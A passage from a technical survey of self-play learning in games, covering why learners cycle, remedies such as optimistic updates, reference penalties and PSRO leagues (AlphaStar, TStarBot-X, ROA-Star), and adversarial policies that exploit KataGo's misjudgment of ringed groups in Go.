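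Learning rules other than the replicator rule also circle. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a family of rules called *follow the regularised leader*, which add up each action's past payoffs and choose the strategy with the highest total, minus a penalty that keeps the choice smooth. The penalty is applied only once while the payoff totals keep growing, so it does not stop the motion. The paper proves a recurrence theorem for two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium that gives every action some probability. If the players learn in continuous time, then from almost every starting point their strategies return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often.

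The proof tracks the differences between the actions' accumulated payoffs and has two main ingredients:

1. The motion preserves volume, because a player's payoffs depend on the opponent's strategy and not on its own. A cloud of starting points can change shape but cannot shrink to a single point.
2. A certain quantity stays constant, which keeps the payoff differences bounded. For replicator dynamics in rock-paper-scissors, this amounts to the product of all six probabilities, three for each player.

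The return then follows from Henri Poincaré's 1890 theorem that a volume-preserving motion in a bounded space must keep coming back close to where it started. This holds even if the two players use different penalties.

If no equilibrium uses every action, the players gradually stop playing the actions that no equilibrium uses and keep shifting among the rest. They settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and it involves no randomness. Each player's *regret*, the amount by which the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have beaten its average payoff, shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is time. Such rules are usually guaranteed to shrink regret, but regret can shrink even while the players cycle forever.

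### Cycling in trained networks

These results concern players that adjust their probabilities directly, whereas a network adjusts parameters that each affect many probabilities. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Flokas and Piliouras, 2019) analysed games in which the players control the inputs of a smooth function whose outputs compete. Learning in these games can also recur or cycle, and it can settle at a point that is not an equilibrium of the underlying game.

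Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020) show the cycling in a small experiment in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*. They trained neural networks to play ten-round matches of rock-paper-scissors, in which the players remember the last three rounds. They used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the policy moves in each update. They saved 100 versions over 12,800 matches and played every version against every other.

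Under vanilla self-play, each version of the network beat its immediate predecessors but alternated between winning and losing against those further back. When the opponent was instead a random version from the whole history, which resembles fictitious play, most versions beat most of their predecessors. When opponents came only from the later half of the history, the network beat the versions in that window but lost to those just outside it.

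Each pair played only 30 matches, so each win rate has a standard error of about nine percentage points, and the published results come from a single run that the researchers call representative. But sampling noise would scatter wins and losses at random and would not easily produce alternating bands across 100 versions.

Hernandez and colleagues also compared the saved versions as groups, using the best mixture of each group's members. To their surprise, the vanilla group did at least as well as the others. It soon included versions that played close to pure rock, pure paper and pure scissors, which can be combined into an unexploitable mixture. The run's saved versions could therefore make a very good player together, even though its final network was not one by itself.

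### Looking one step ahead

*Optimistic* updates change one term in the rule. Instead of the latest payoffs, they use a forecast of the next ones, which assumes that the latest change will repeat itself:

$$x_i \leftarrow \frac{x_i\,e^{\eta\,(2u_i^{t}-u_i^{t-1})}}{Z}$$

On a circular path, a step along the current direction lands slightly outside the circle. If the player could use the payoffs from its next position, the step would bend inwards. The forecast approximates those payoffs and takes little computation. Near the equal mixture in rock-paper-scissors with η = 0.3, each plain step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by about 1.015, while each optimistic step eventually multiplies it by about 0.984. Over 100 steps, plain steps would more than quadruple a small distance, while optimistic steps would reduce it to about a fifth.

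By 2021, researchers had shown that optimistic multiplicative weights has last-iterate convergence at a linear rate in two-player zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium. A linear rate here means that the distance to the equilibrium eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, but convergence can still be slow. In *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) found that the time needed can grow exponentially with 1/δ, where δ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. They also proved a matching lower bound, so a better analysis cannot remove this exponential dependence.

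The slowness comes from the edge of the strategy space, where some actions have tiny probabilities. The accumulated payoff of such an action must change a great deal before its probability changes noticeably, so the inward correction becomes very weak. Lazarsfeld and colleagues ran 1,500 steps on two games with two actions per player. Convergence was much slower when the equilibrium probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1 than when they were equal. Good play in a large game probably includes many actions with probabilities well below 0.1.

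However, for these two-action games, the same paper guarantees that at least one pair of strategies in the first T steps has a combined exploitability at most roughly proportional to 1/√T, whatever the equilibrium. That pair may not be the last one, so finding it requires measuring exploitability during learning.

The October 2026 paper by Lazarsfeld and colleagues extends linear last-iterate convergence to *harmonic games*, which can have many players. In these games, for any combination of actions, the players' gains and losses from changing only their own action cancel out when suitably weighted. The result requires a mild technical condition. The equilibrium need not be unique, and the starting point determines which one the players reach. Both 2026 papers assume that every player sees the exact expected payoff of each of its actions, whereas a network in self-play gets noisy results,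 and only for the moves it tried.

### A penalty for leaving a reference strategy

Another way to stop the circling is to charge the learner, at every step, for differing from a fixed reference strategy. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, call their version *magnetic mirror descent* and the reference the "magnet". With ρ for the reference and α for the strength of the penalty, the update is

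$$x_i \leftarrow \frac{1}{Z}\left[x_i\,\rho_i^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta u_i}\right]^{\frac{1}{1+\alpha\eta}}$$

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to zero gives back multiplicative weights.

When the reference in rock-paper-scissors is the equal mixture, the payoffs still push the player around the loop, and in continuous time that push leaves the product r × p × s unchanged. The penalty pulls the three probabilities towards one another, which always raises the product, so the player spirals inward. With α and η both at 0.3, the first step from (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) raises the product from 0.03125 to 0.0320, whereas the same step without the penalty lowered it.

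Sokota and colleagues proved that the spiral converges at a linear rate if the step size η is small enough relative to the penalty α. For payoffs between −1 and 1, η must be no larger than α. The distance to the resting point, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ), then shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + αη per step, which is a reduction of about 8% in the example.

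The spiral ends at the equal mixture only because the reference was already the equilibrium. In general, the resting point is a compromise between earning a high payoff and staying near the reference. When the reference is uniform, game theorists call this point a *quantal response equilibrium*. A weaker penalty moves the resting point closer to the Nash equilibrium, but it also damps the cycling less and requires smaller steps.

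Moving the reference avoids much of this trade-off. In rock-paper-scissors, a reference of (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) has an exploitability of 0.25. With a penalty strength of 0.3, the player settles at about (0.37, 0.37, 0.26), which has an exploitability of 0.10. If that strategy becomes the new reference and the player settles again, the exploitability falls to about 0.05. Each round removes part of the remaining bias without weakening the penalty.

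This is the idea behind *regularised Nash dynamics*, or R-NaD. It builds the penalty into the rewards, so a player loses reward for favouring an action more than the reference does, and the opponent gains the same amount. *NashDreamer* (2026) points out that this keeps the game zero-sum, and that magnetic mirror descent instead restrains the policy update itself. According to the same paper, there is no known convergence proof for magnetic mirror descent when the reference moves or the penalty fades.

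A fixed uniform reference is equivalent to an *entropy bonus*, a small reward for randomness that many reinforcement learning programs include. The PPO networks that cycled in the experiment by Hernandez and colleagues had an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01, which was presumably too weak to stop the cycling given the size of the updates.

### Stratego

Stratego is a serious test of these methods because each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and games often last hundreds of moves. Programs before 2022 barely reached amateur level. DeepMind's DeepNash learned the game through self-play with R-NaD and used no search during play. It played human experts on the Gravon games platform and ranked in the top three, both for 2022 and all time.

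Ataraxos, the system described in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), went further and beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. The games were spread over three weeks, and Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to his play, so he had time to look for a weakness and exploit it. Visitors to the 2025 world championship won 2 of their 40 games against it.

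Ataraxos uses a fixed reference policy, which picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for it. The penalty and the updates start large and shrink together during training, much as the condition linking η and α would suggest, although the theorem does not cover a shrinking penalty. The program remained weak when the penalty shrank too slowly. When it shrank too fast, the program improved quickly at first, but then lost most of its randomness, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.

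Sokota and colleagues estimate that training Ataraxos took about one five-hundredth as much computing as training DeepNash and a thirtieth of the self-play games. We cannot attribute the whole result to the damping schedule, because Ataraxos also has a different network and a much faster simulator, and it searches during play, which DeepNash did not do.

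## Training against a population: fictitious play, leagues and exploiters

Optimistic updates and reference penalties change how a single learner updates, while the other main remedy for cycling changes its opponents. The learner stores its earlier versions and trains against a mixture of them, so it starts losing games as soon as it forgets how to beat any of them. Fictitious play, the simplest case, weights all earlier versions equally. Later systems choose the mixture more carefully, and some add agents trained only to find weaknesses in other agents.

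### The response-oracle loop

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, described a loop that covers most of these methods, which they called *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO). An oracle here is a training procedure that takes a mixture of opponents and returns a new agent that does well against it. The loop has four steps:

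1. Play every pair of agents in the population against each other and record the average results in a payoff table.
2. Use the table to compute a mixture over the population, usually a Nash equilibrium.
3. Train a new agent to do as well as possible against opponents drawn from that mixture.
4. Add the new agent to the population, fill in its results in the table, and repeat.

The opponents stay frozen during step 3, so the new agent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem and not a moving target.

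A small game from McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020), in *Pipeline PSRO*, shows why the mixture matters. It is rock-paper-scissors with a fourth strategy, here called the master, which beats each of the other three by 0.4 points a game. Starting from rock, the loop runs as follows:

| Round | Population | Equilibrium over it | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper, winning 1 |
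| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors, winning 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Master, winning 0.4 |
| 4 | All four | Master | Nothing wins |

A learner that responds only to its last opponent never finds the master, which is the best response only to a mixture of moves. Against rock alone, paper earns 1 and the master only 0.4. The same pattern holds against paper and scissors, so the learner cycles through the three moves forever.

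Lanctot and colleagues showed that several older methods differ only in the mixture they use in step 2. Repeated best response puts all the weight on the newest stored agent, and fictitious play weights all stored agents equally. The *double oracle* algorithm uses the Nash equilibrium. It always reaches an equilibrium of a finite two-player zero-sum game if step 3 returns true best responses, though in the worst case only after adding every strategy in the game.

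Fictitious play ignores the payoff table, so it may keep producing the same responses. An agent trained only against an equilibrium may play badly against opponents the equilibrium leaves out. As a compromise, Lanctot and colleagues gave every stored agent at least a small probability of being chosen as an opponent.

### Training each agent on its strengths

The loop can also stop too early for some purposes. In the disc game, three agents close to the centre can beat one another in a cycle, each by a tiny margin. Their equilibrium mixture is equivalent to the centre, which nobody can beat, so the loop ends. The mixture is unexploitable, but the three agents would win very little from an opponent who always plays the same way. Three agents near the rim would win much more.

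Balduzzi and colleagues wanted populations that could do both, and proposed a *rectified* variant of PSRO. Each agent with a positive equilibrium probability trains only against the members it already beats or ties, weighted by their equilibrium probabilities. This builds on the agent's strengths, where one would normally work on its weaknesses. Training rock against paper makes it more like scissors, and training each of the three against the one that beats it pulls them towards one another. Training rock against scissors pushes it outwards and makes it a more decisive rock.

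They tested the variant on Blotto, with 10 coins to divide over three areas, and on a related smooth game called Differentiable Lotto. Every method got the same number of calls to the best-response trainer. To compare two methods, they found each population's best mixture against the other and took the expected result, which they call *relative population performance*. The rectified variant outperformed the alternatives over a wide range of budgets. Responding to the equilibrium and responding to the plain average did about equally well, and self-play did worst.

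Self-play did poorly partly because the comparison included only its final agent. When the researchers kept all its versions, it slightly beat the equilibrium and average methods in Blotto, though it still came last in Lotto. Hernandez and colleagues found something similar in rock-paper-scissors, where the saved versions of a cycling network combined to make a good player.

A population can score well on relative population performance by beating its rivals and still lose to a strategy that none of them contains. McAleer and colleagues used their four-strategy game to prove that this can happen with the rectified variant. Once the population holds rock, paper and scissors, rock trains against an equal mixture of rock and scissors. Rock earns 0.5 against that mixture and the master earns 0.4, so the best response is rock, which the population already has. The same happens for paper and scissors,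 so the variant stops without adding the master, which would beat any mixture of the three.

The rectified variant also rarely converged in random games with 60 strategies, and it never reached low exploitability in Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) had already reported that the variant converged prematurely in poker and added little diversity to the population, although that was its purpose. The same paper notes that Balduzzi and colleagues designed the variant for symmetric games, and poker is not symmetric. That is a fair defence of the original work, but it does not explain McAleer and colleagues' results, because their small games were symmetric and they made Leduc symmetric by training one policy to play both seats.

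Pipeline PSRO speeds up the original loop by training several agents at once, each against the equilibrium of all the agents below it. Only the lowest agent still training faces a completely frozen population, and the system freezes that agent too when it stops improving. The agents above it have already been training by then, and the method keeps the guarantee of the double oracle algorithm. In Barrage Stratego, a version with eight pieces a side, the resulting population won 71% of its games against existing programs, although those programs were weaker than intermediate human players.

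### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build an army and fight, and they see only the parts of the map near their own units. Each player chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units. According to DeepMind, even fictitious self-play did not produce strong agents in this game. The AlphaStar team therefore trained only some agents to beat every opponent. Similarly, a friend who practises one attack against a human player can help that player improve, even if the attack would fail against other people.

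Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, give the details. The league had 12 agents in training and a growing store of frozen copies, called players:

| Agent | Number | Opponents | Return to the starting network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3, one per race | 35% current main agents, 50% all stored players, 15% forgotten opponents and past main exploiters | Never |
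| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or older versions of them when it is losing badly | Every time the league stores a copy |
| League exploiter | 6 | All stored players | 25% chance each time the league stores a copy |

The exploiters exist to improve the main agents, which are the league's final product. The league stored a copy of an exploiter once it beat all its targets in more than 70% of games, or after a time limit. Resetting the exploiter at that point makes its next attack more likely to be different. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) calculated in *TStarBot-X* that a main exploiter restarted about once a day and a league exploiter about every two days.

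When an agent A plays against stored players, the league chooses among them by *prioritised fictitious self-play* (PFSP). The probability of meeting player B is

$$P(B) = \frac{f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C} f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } C])}, \qquad f_{\text{hard}}(x) = (1-x)^p$$

where the sum runs over all the candidates and p is a positive number that sets how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. An opponent that A always beats gets no games at all.

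Suppose a main agent beats 100 old players 98% of the time, but beats one new exploiter only 20% of the time. Uniform sampling would give the exploiter about 1% of the games. Learning to beat it 98% of the time would raise the average win rate only from 97.2% to 98%, so the agent could score nearly as well without fixing the weakness. PFSP with p = 2 would give the exploiter 94% of the games. It approximates training for the best worst-case result, rather than the best average result as uniform sampling does.

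An agent that always loses learns little, so games against very hard opponents can also be wasted. For main exploiters and struggling main agents, the league instead uses f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about equal strength.

### What each part contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts separately in a much smaller setting. They used one map, one match-up (Protoss against Protoss) and 10 billion training steps, about a twentieth of each agent's total in the full run. Unless a test required otherwise, they trained only main agents, which played half their games against their current selves and half against opponents chosen by PFSP.

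Main agents alone reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The rating formula uses *e* where the chess formula uses 10, so the total gain of 284 points means winning roughly 70% of games against the weaker version, compared with 84% in chess. Relative population performance, the team's measure of exploitability, rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%.

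The Elo result is probably better evidence than relative population performance that exploiters help the main agent. Relative population performance compares whole leagues, and a league's mixture can include its exploiters, so adding them could raise the score even if the main agent learned nothing. The Elo test could also favor agents trained with exploiters, because its opponents included 20 league exploiters and 20 main agents from the full league, whose styles may have been more familiar to such agents. But the opponents also included 17 agents that followed chosen human strategies and had trained without exploiters.

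A second comparison left out the exploiters and varied the main agent's opponents:

| Opponents | Elo | Worst win rate against its own past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Current self only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current self, half PFSP | 1,540 | About 70% |
| PFSP only | 1,273 | About 70% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | About 70% |

Plain self-play had almost the same Elo as the best mixture, so a team that looked only at Elo would have seen little reason to store old opponents. But averaged over training, plain self-play won only 46% of games against its hardest past version, which means it regularly lost to a version it had already replaced. Playing only past versions prevented this forgetting but made learning much slower. The mixture learned nearly as fast as plain self-play and remembered nearly as well as training only against past versions.

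### The full run

The full league trained for 44 days and stored almost 900 players. On the official game server, the final main agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players and reached Grandmaster, the top tier, with all three races.

The results among all the league's players contained about 3 million rock-paper-scissors loops with at least one exploiter, counting only loops in which every win rate was at least 70%. Only about 200 loops consisted entirely of main agents. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so they improved despite the game's many cycles, as one would hope if the population is large enough to cover the loops at each level.

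Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge an important limit of the human test. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, so opponents did not know they were facing it and could not study it over many games. The result measures AlphaStar's strength against people who meet it once or twice, not how far someone could exploit it under repeated play.

The main exploiters became less successful as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust, and the main agents' improving results against the 17 human-style test strategies support this view. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, favour another explanation, that the exploiters were getting worse at finding weaknesses that still existed. Their evidence includes AlphaStar's published games, in which Grandmaster players beat it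 easily with unusual attacks such as the cannon rush, an early assault with defensive buildings. The 17 test strategies had included a cannon rush. An exploiter's failure is therefore weak evidence that an agent is robust unless one knows how good the exploiter is at finding weaknesses.

### Cheaper leagues

OpenAI Five trained against an 80–20 mix of current and older opponents, without exploiters. Much of the variety in its training came from randomising the heroes and the items they bought. Berner and colleagues held a public trial partly to see whether anyone could exploit it consistently. It lost 42 games. Human teams abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, and excluding those, it lost about 1%. The team could not test every design choice separately, so although this simple mixture was sufficient for Dota 2 at enormous scale, we don't know whether the old opponents were necessary.

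AlphaStar's training method can fail at smaller scale. Han and colleagues at Tencent rebuilt it for Zerg-against-Zerg games, with about one thirtieth of AlphaStar's training speed. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the rest of the league used few other units.

Resetting the exploiters seems to have been a large part of the problem. AlphaStar's exploiters could start from an imitation of human play and catch up with the main agent within a single training period. Tencent's starting network was weaker, and giving its exploiters as many steps as AlphaStar's would have taken more than 10 days per period. With shorter periods, they could hardly catch up with a main agent that never reset, so they stopped being useful opponents.

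Han and colleagues instead built TStarBot-X, which used two new kinds of exploiter. Some started from networks that imitated one particular human strategy, such as a worker rush. Others resumed from an earlier exploiter that still won between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent, so useful attacks could keep developing. In seven-day tests, the new exploiters made the main agent clearly stronger, although the league as a whole scored only slightly higher. This is good evidence that diverse opponents help, since the benefit appeared in the agent that trained against them.

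The final version also included handwritten rules about which units counter which, and a penalty for moving too far from the agent's own version of about 12 hours earlier. The penalty is close to the moving reference strategy used to damp cycling. After 57 days, TStarBot-X beat two Master-level players 11–0 and 13–0 and two Grandmasters 7–0 and 4–1. These were short series on one map with one race.

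Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, gave each exploiter a goal. Their system, ROA-Star, keeps a list of human opening plans and records how often the main agent wins with each plan and how accurately it executes it. One group of exploiters starts from the current main agent and perfects a plan that already wins often. Another starts from the imitation network and learns a plan that the main agent executes poorly. Each exploiter keeps its plan until its next reset, which gives it time to learn the plan well.

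The ROA-Star team compared its system with its own 10-day reconstruction of AlphaStar, using the same computing power for both. The lowest win rate of ROA-Star's main agent against any agent in the two leagues was 44%, compared with 1% for the reconstruction's main agent. Their average win rates were much closer, at 84.1% and 70.2%. ROA-Star also learned to predict the opponent's strategy and received a reward for useful scouting, so the improvement can't all be attributed to its exploiters. In shorter tests, however, goal-directed exploiters worked better than exploiters with randomly chosen plans.

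Three professionals each played the final ROA-Star agent 20 times and tried to find its weaknesses, a repeated-play test that AlphaStar had not undergone. The agent beat one of them 12–8 and tied the other two 10–10. Its win rate started high and fell as the players learned, so a short match would have made it look considerably stronger. None of the players found a way to beat it consistently.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

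Some recent work uses exploiters to test an agent but not to train it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, an agent that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by playing its current self. The researchers froze checkpoints of Solly and trained separate agents to beat each one. These agents won less against later checkpoints, down to about 0.25 units a round. The trend is encouraging, but as with any trained exploiter, the result is only a lower bound on how much an opponent could win.

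*AlphaExploitem* (2026) questions the goal of reaching an equilibrium. An equilibrium strategy in poker does not lose on average, but it may win little from poor players. The agent therefore trains on games against a fixed-size league of strong opponents, a set of handmade flawed players and a buffer of its own old versions. Each new league member replaces the one with the lowest Elo rating. In a game where strategies beat one another in a loop, that rule could remove the only member that beats the newest agent, so the buffer may matter for stability as well as variety.

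*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) automates the choice of mixture in step 2 of PSRO. It uses AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite and test programs, to search for one rule for choosing training opponents and another for evaluating the population. The search uses exact best responses, which keeps the noise of reinforcement learning out of the comparison but also leaves out the hardest part of a large game, computing those responses. Other papers address the resources the loop requires, including *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026).

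### Strategies that no member can find

PSRO's guarantee assumes that step 3 finds a true best response, but reinforcement learning can find only the strategies its exploration reaches. If playing the master in the four-strategy game took thousands of correct actions in a row, the learner would probably never find it. The loop would then stop at an equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors, and the exploitability computed from the payoff table would be 0 when the true value was 0.4. Adding more agents with the same exploration limits would not help.

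StarCraft II has many strategies like this. Vinyals and colleagues describe an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. Air units might be better, but they need a long sequence of preparations and different tactics, and the agent's first attempts lose games. It therefore gets more reward for returning to ground units. Exploiters face the same obstacle, and DeepMind judged that even a diverse league would have had almost no chance of succeeding without prior knowledge.

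AlphaStar got that knowledge from 971,000 recorded human games. Every agent began as a network trained to imitate the players in those games. Reinforcement learning then penalized each agent when its action probabilities moved away from that original network's. This penalty has the same form as the pull towards a reference strategy that damps cycling, but its main purpose in AlphaStar was to keep human strategies in use. Main agents also received extra rewards in some games for following an opening plan taken from a human game.

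The small-scale tests show how much this mattered:

| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human opening plans | 1,540 |

The agent without human games was weaker than the game's "very easy" built-in opponent, which rated 418. When the agent started from imitation, reinforcement learning added only 84 points. The penalty that pulled it towards human play added 380, more than both types of exploiter together. These results suggest that the pull towards human play was at least as important as the league's structure, but the tests were short and used no exploiters, so they do not prove that a full league would fail without human games.

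Even with this help, AlphaStar's range of strategies stayed narrow in places. Han and colleagues reviewed its published games and found that its Zerg agent built the same four types of fighting and support units in every match against another Zerg.

Some games can be learned without human games to learn from. AlphaZero started with random moves, and random chess games still produce checkmates that it could learn from. OpenAI Five did not imitate human games, but its designers wrote rewards for intermediate achievements such as collecting resources, and they scripted the order in which heroes bought items. In StarCraft II, the rules settled every result correctly, but correct results alone could not provide strategies worth trying, and human games supplied these. Language models may be another source of strategies, and *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses one to write new policies as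 programs.

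## Stalls and blind spots without a cycle

Self-play can stall even in a perfectly ranked game, where no cycle is possible. The simplest cause is a mismatch in strength between the learner and its opponents.

### When every game ends the same way

Under the Elo formula, a small rise in player A's rating changes its expected score at the rate

$$\frac{\partial E_A}{\partial R_A} = \frac{\ln 10}{400}\,E_A\,(1-E_A)$$

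The product on the right is largest when the players are evenly matched and shrinks towards zero as the expected score nears 0% or 100%. The table shows how much 10 extra rating points add to the expected score at different rating leads. The last column gives the number of games after which that gain equals one standard error, ignoring draws.

| Rating lead | Expected score | Gain from 10 more points | Games needed |
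|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.4 percentage points | 1,200 |
| 400 | 91% | 0.5 | 3,700 |
| 800 | 99% | 0.06 | 31,000 |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 0.006 | 300,000 |

The same numbers apply to the weaker player. If it wins 1% of its games, about half of all batches of 64 games contain no win, and those batches give no reason to prefer one move over another.

Vanilla self-play avoids this problem because its players are evenly matched, but the problem returns when the opponent is a separate learner, such as an exploiter. For its struggling agents, AlphaStar chose opponents in proportion to x(1 − x), which is exactly the factor in the formula above.

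Researchers in coevolution, who evolve two populations against each other, call the loss of signal *disengagement*. Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack demonstrated it in 2001 with a very simple game. Each player was a string of bits, its strength was the number of ones, and the stronger player won. Players reproduced according to their results against a sample of the other population. Both populations improved while their strengths overlapped. Once every member of one population was stronger than every member of the other, it won every game, and selection could no longer favor the stronger players within either population.

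But mutation continued, and random changes to a good string usually make it worse. In a string of 100 bits with 90 ones, a random flip removes a one nine times out of ten. Both populations therefore drifted back towards middling strength until they overlapped again. This can produce a *mediocre stable state*, in which the players keep competing and changing but stay well below the best possible strength. Gradient training has no mutation, so a disengaged network is more likely to stay the same than to get worse, although an entropy bonus would push it towards random play.

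Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, seem to have encountered disengagement when they trained a network to beat their own version of AlphaZero at chess. The network learned to beat the copy saved after 50,000 training steps, but none of those saved after 100,000 or more. They think it could not find a first win against the later copies and so had nothing to learn from.

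### Strategies that lose until the learner masters them

Evenly matched opponents do not guarantee a useful signal either. Suppose a learner wins 50% of its games against its copy. A new ten-step plan would win 90% of games if every step went right, but only 20% otherwise. A learner that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the plan in 35% of its attempts and wins 44% of those games overall, which is worse than its usual play, so training makes the plan rarer. At 95% accuracy per step, the plan would win 62% and training would reinforce it, but the learner could reach that accuracy only by practising the plan.

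AlphaStar avoided this problem by starting from human games. In pure self-play, the training chart doesn't show whether the learner has found the best strategy or keeps abandoning a better one too early.

### Positions that neither copy visits

A learner can also be weak in positions that hardly ever come up in training, and the best-studied example is in Go. Players place stones on a grid and capture an opponent's connected group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. When a group forms a closed ring, KataGo's network often rates it as safe even though it is close to capture.

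Self-play is poorly suited to correcting this error because both sides use the same network. If the network rates a ring as safe, its owner is unlikely to defend it and the opponent is unlikely to attack it. Search provides only limited help because it uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues found the weakness by training an attacker against frozen copies of KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The attacker started from random weights and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. To avoid disengagement, they first trained the attacker against an early KataGo network that did not search. As its win rate rose, they moved to stronger networks and then to more search.

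Wang and colleagues' first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by inducing it to pass too early, which ended the game when the computer scoring rules favoured the attacker. Timbers and colleagues had found a similar exploit in their Go program. One can fairly dismiss these wins as a quirk of the scoring, since human players would have counted the Timbers games as wins for the program. Wang and colleagues then blocked the trick with a hand-written rule and trained a second attacker, which found the ring weakness and won by capturing large groups. The second attacker's results against KataGo without the rule are below. A visit is one step of search, so the number of visits is roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

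| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two rates are uncertain by more than 10 percentage points, but more search clearly reduces the weakness without removing it. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture.

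Training the attacker took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs, but even amateurs beat the attacker. This is the loop from amateur to superhuman level that Cebra and Strang mention. KataGo's training did not go around that loop because neither copy of KataGo played the way the attacker does.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, learned it from the attacker's game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that handicap, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. By contrast, Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) reports that the world's strongest professional received two extra stones and a time advantage for a match against KataGo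 in September 2026. KataGo had improved in the meantime, but the contrast still shows that a program's ordinary strength is a poor guide to its worst-case play.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without retraining, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which are superhuman. Those rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should win almost no games against such programs. Human players have since used the attack successfully against both programs and against two others, FineArt and Sai.

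### Scarce data or the wrong kind of network

KataGo's creator, David Wu, explains the error in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Rules of thumb for judging whether an ordinary group will survive fail for rings. Rings are very rare in the training games, so the network extrapolates from ordinary groups and misjudges rings. People usually grasp the exception after a few examples.

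The type of network might also matter. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board mostly in small neighbourhoods, and this may make it hard to detect that a long chain of stones closes on itself. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, a KataGo developer was more than 70% confident that the network type and scarce data were together the main cause.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the weakness comes from convolutional networks by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. The program reached roughly top human level with enough search and won two of three games against professionals. A retrained attacker still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing a ring of stones, so the weakness does not require convolution. Tseng and colleagues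 suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because playing an opponent that reasons identically may discourage exploration.

An experiment by Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, complicates both accounts. They trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. On 24 of the attacker's recorded games, the attack had a 70% chance of succeeding against the convolutional network and a 24% chance against one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. The design of the network therefore seems to matter, although nobody trained a new attacker against the mixed network. Since the convolutional network was vulnerable without any self-play, the weakness probably comes from the absence of rings in the training data, whether that data comes from self-play or from strong human games.

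### Attempts at repair

Starting in December 2022, KataGo's developers added the missing rings to its training data by beginning 0.08% of self-play games from positions that contained them. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The change stopped the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network using only 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won again, still by capturing a ring.

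| Defence | KataGo's visits per move | Retrained attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, May 2023 network | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

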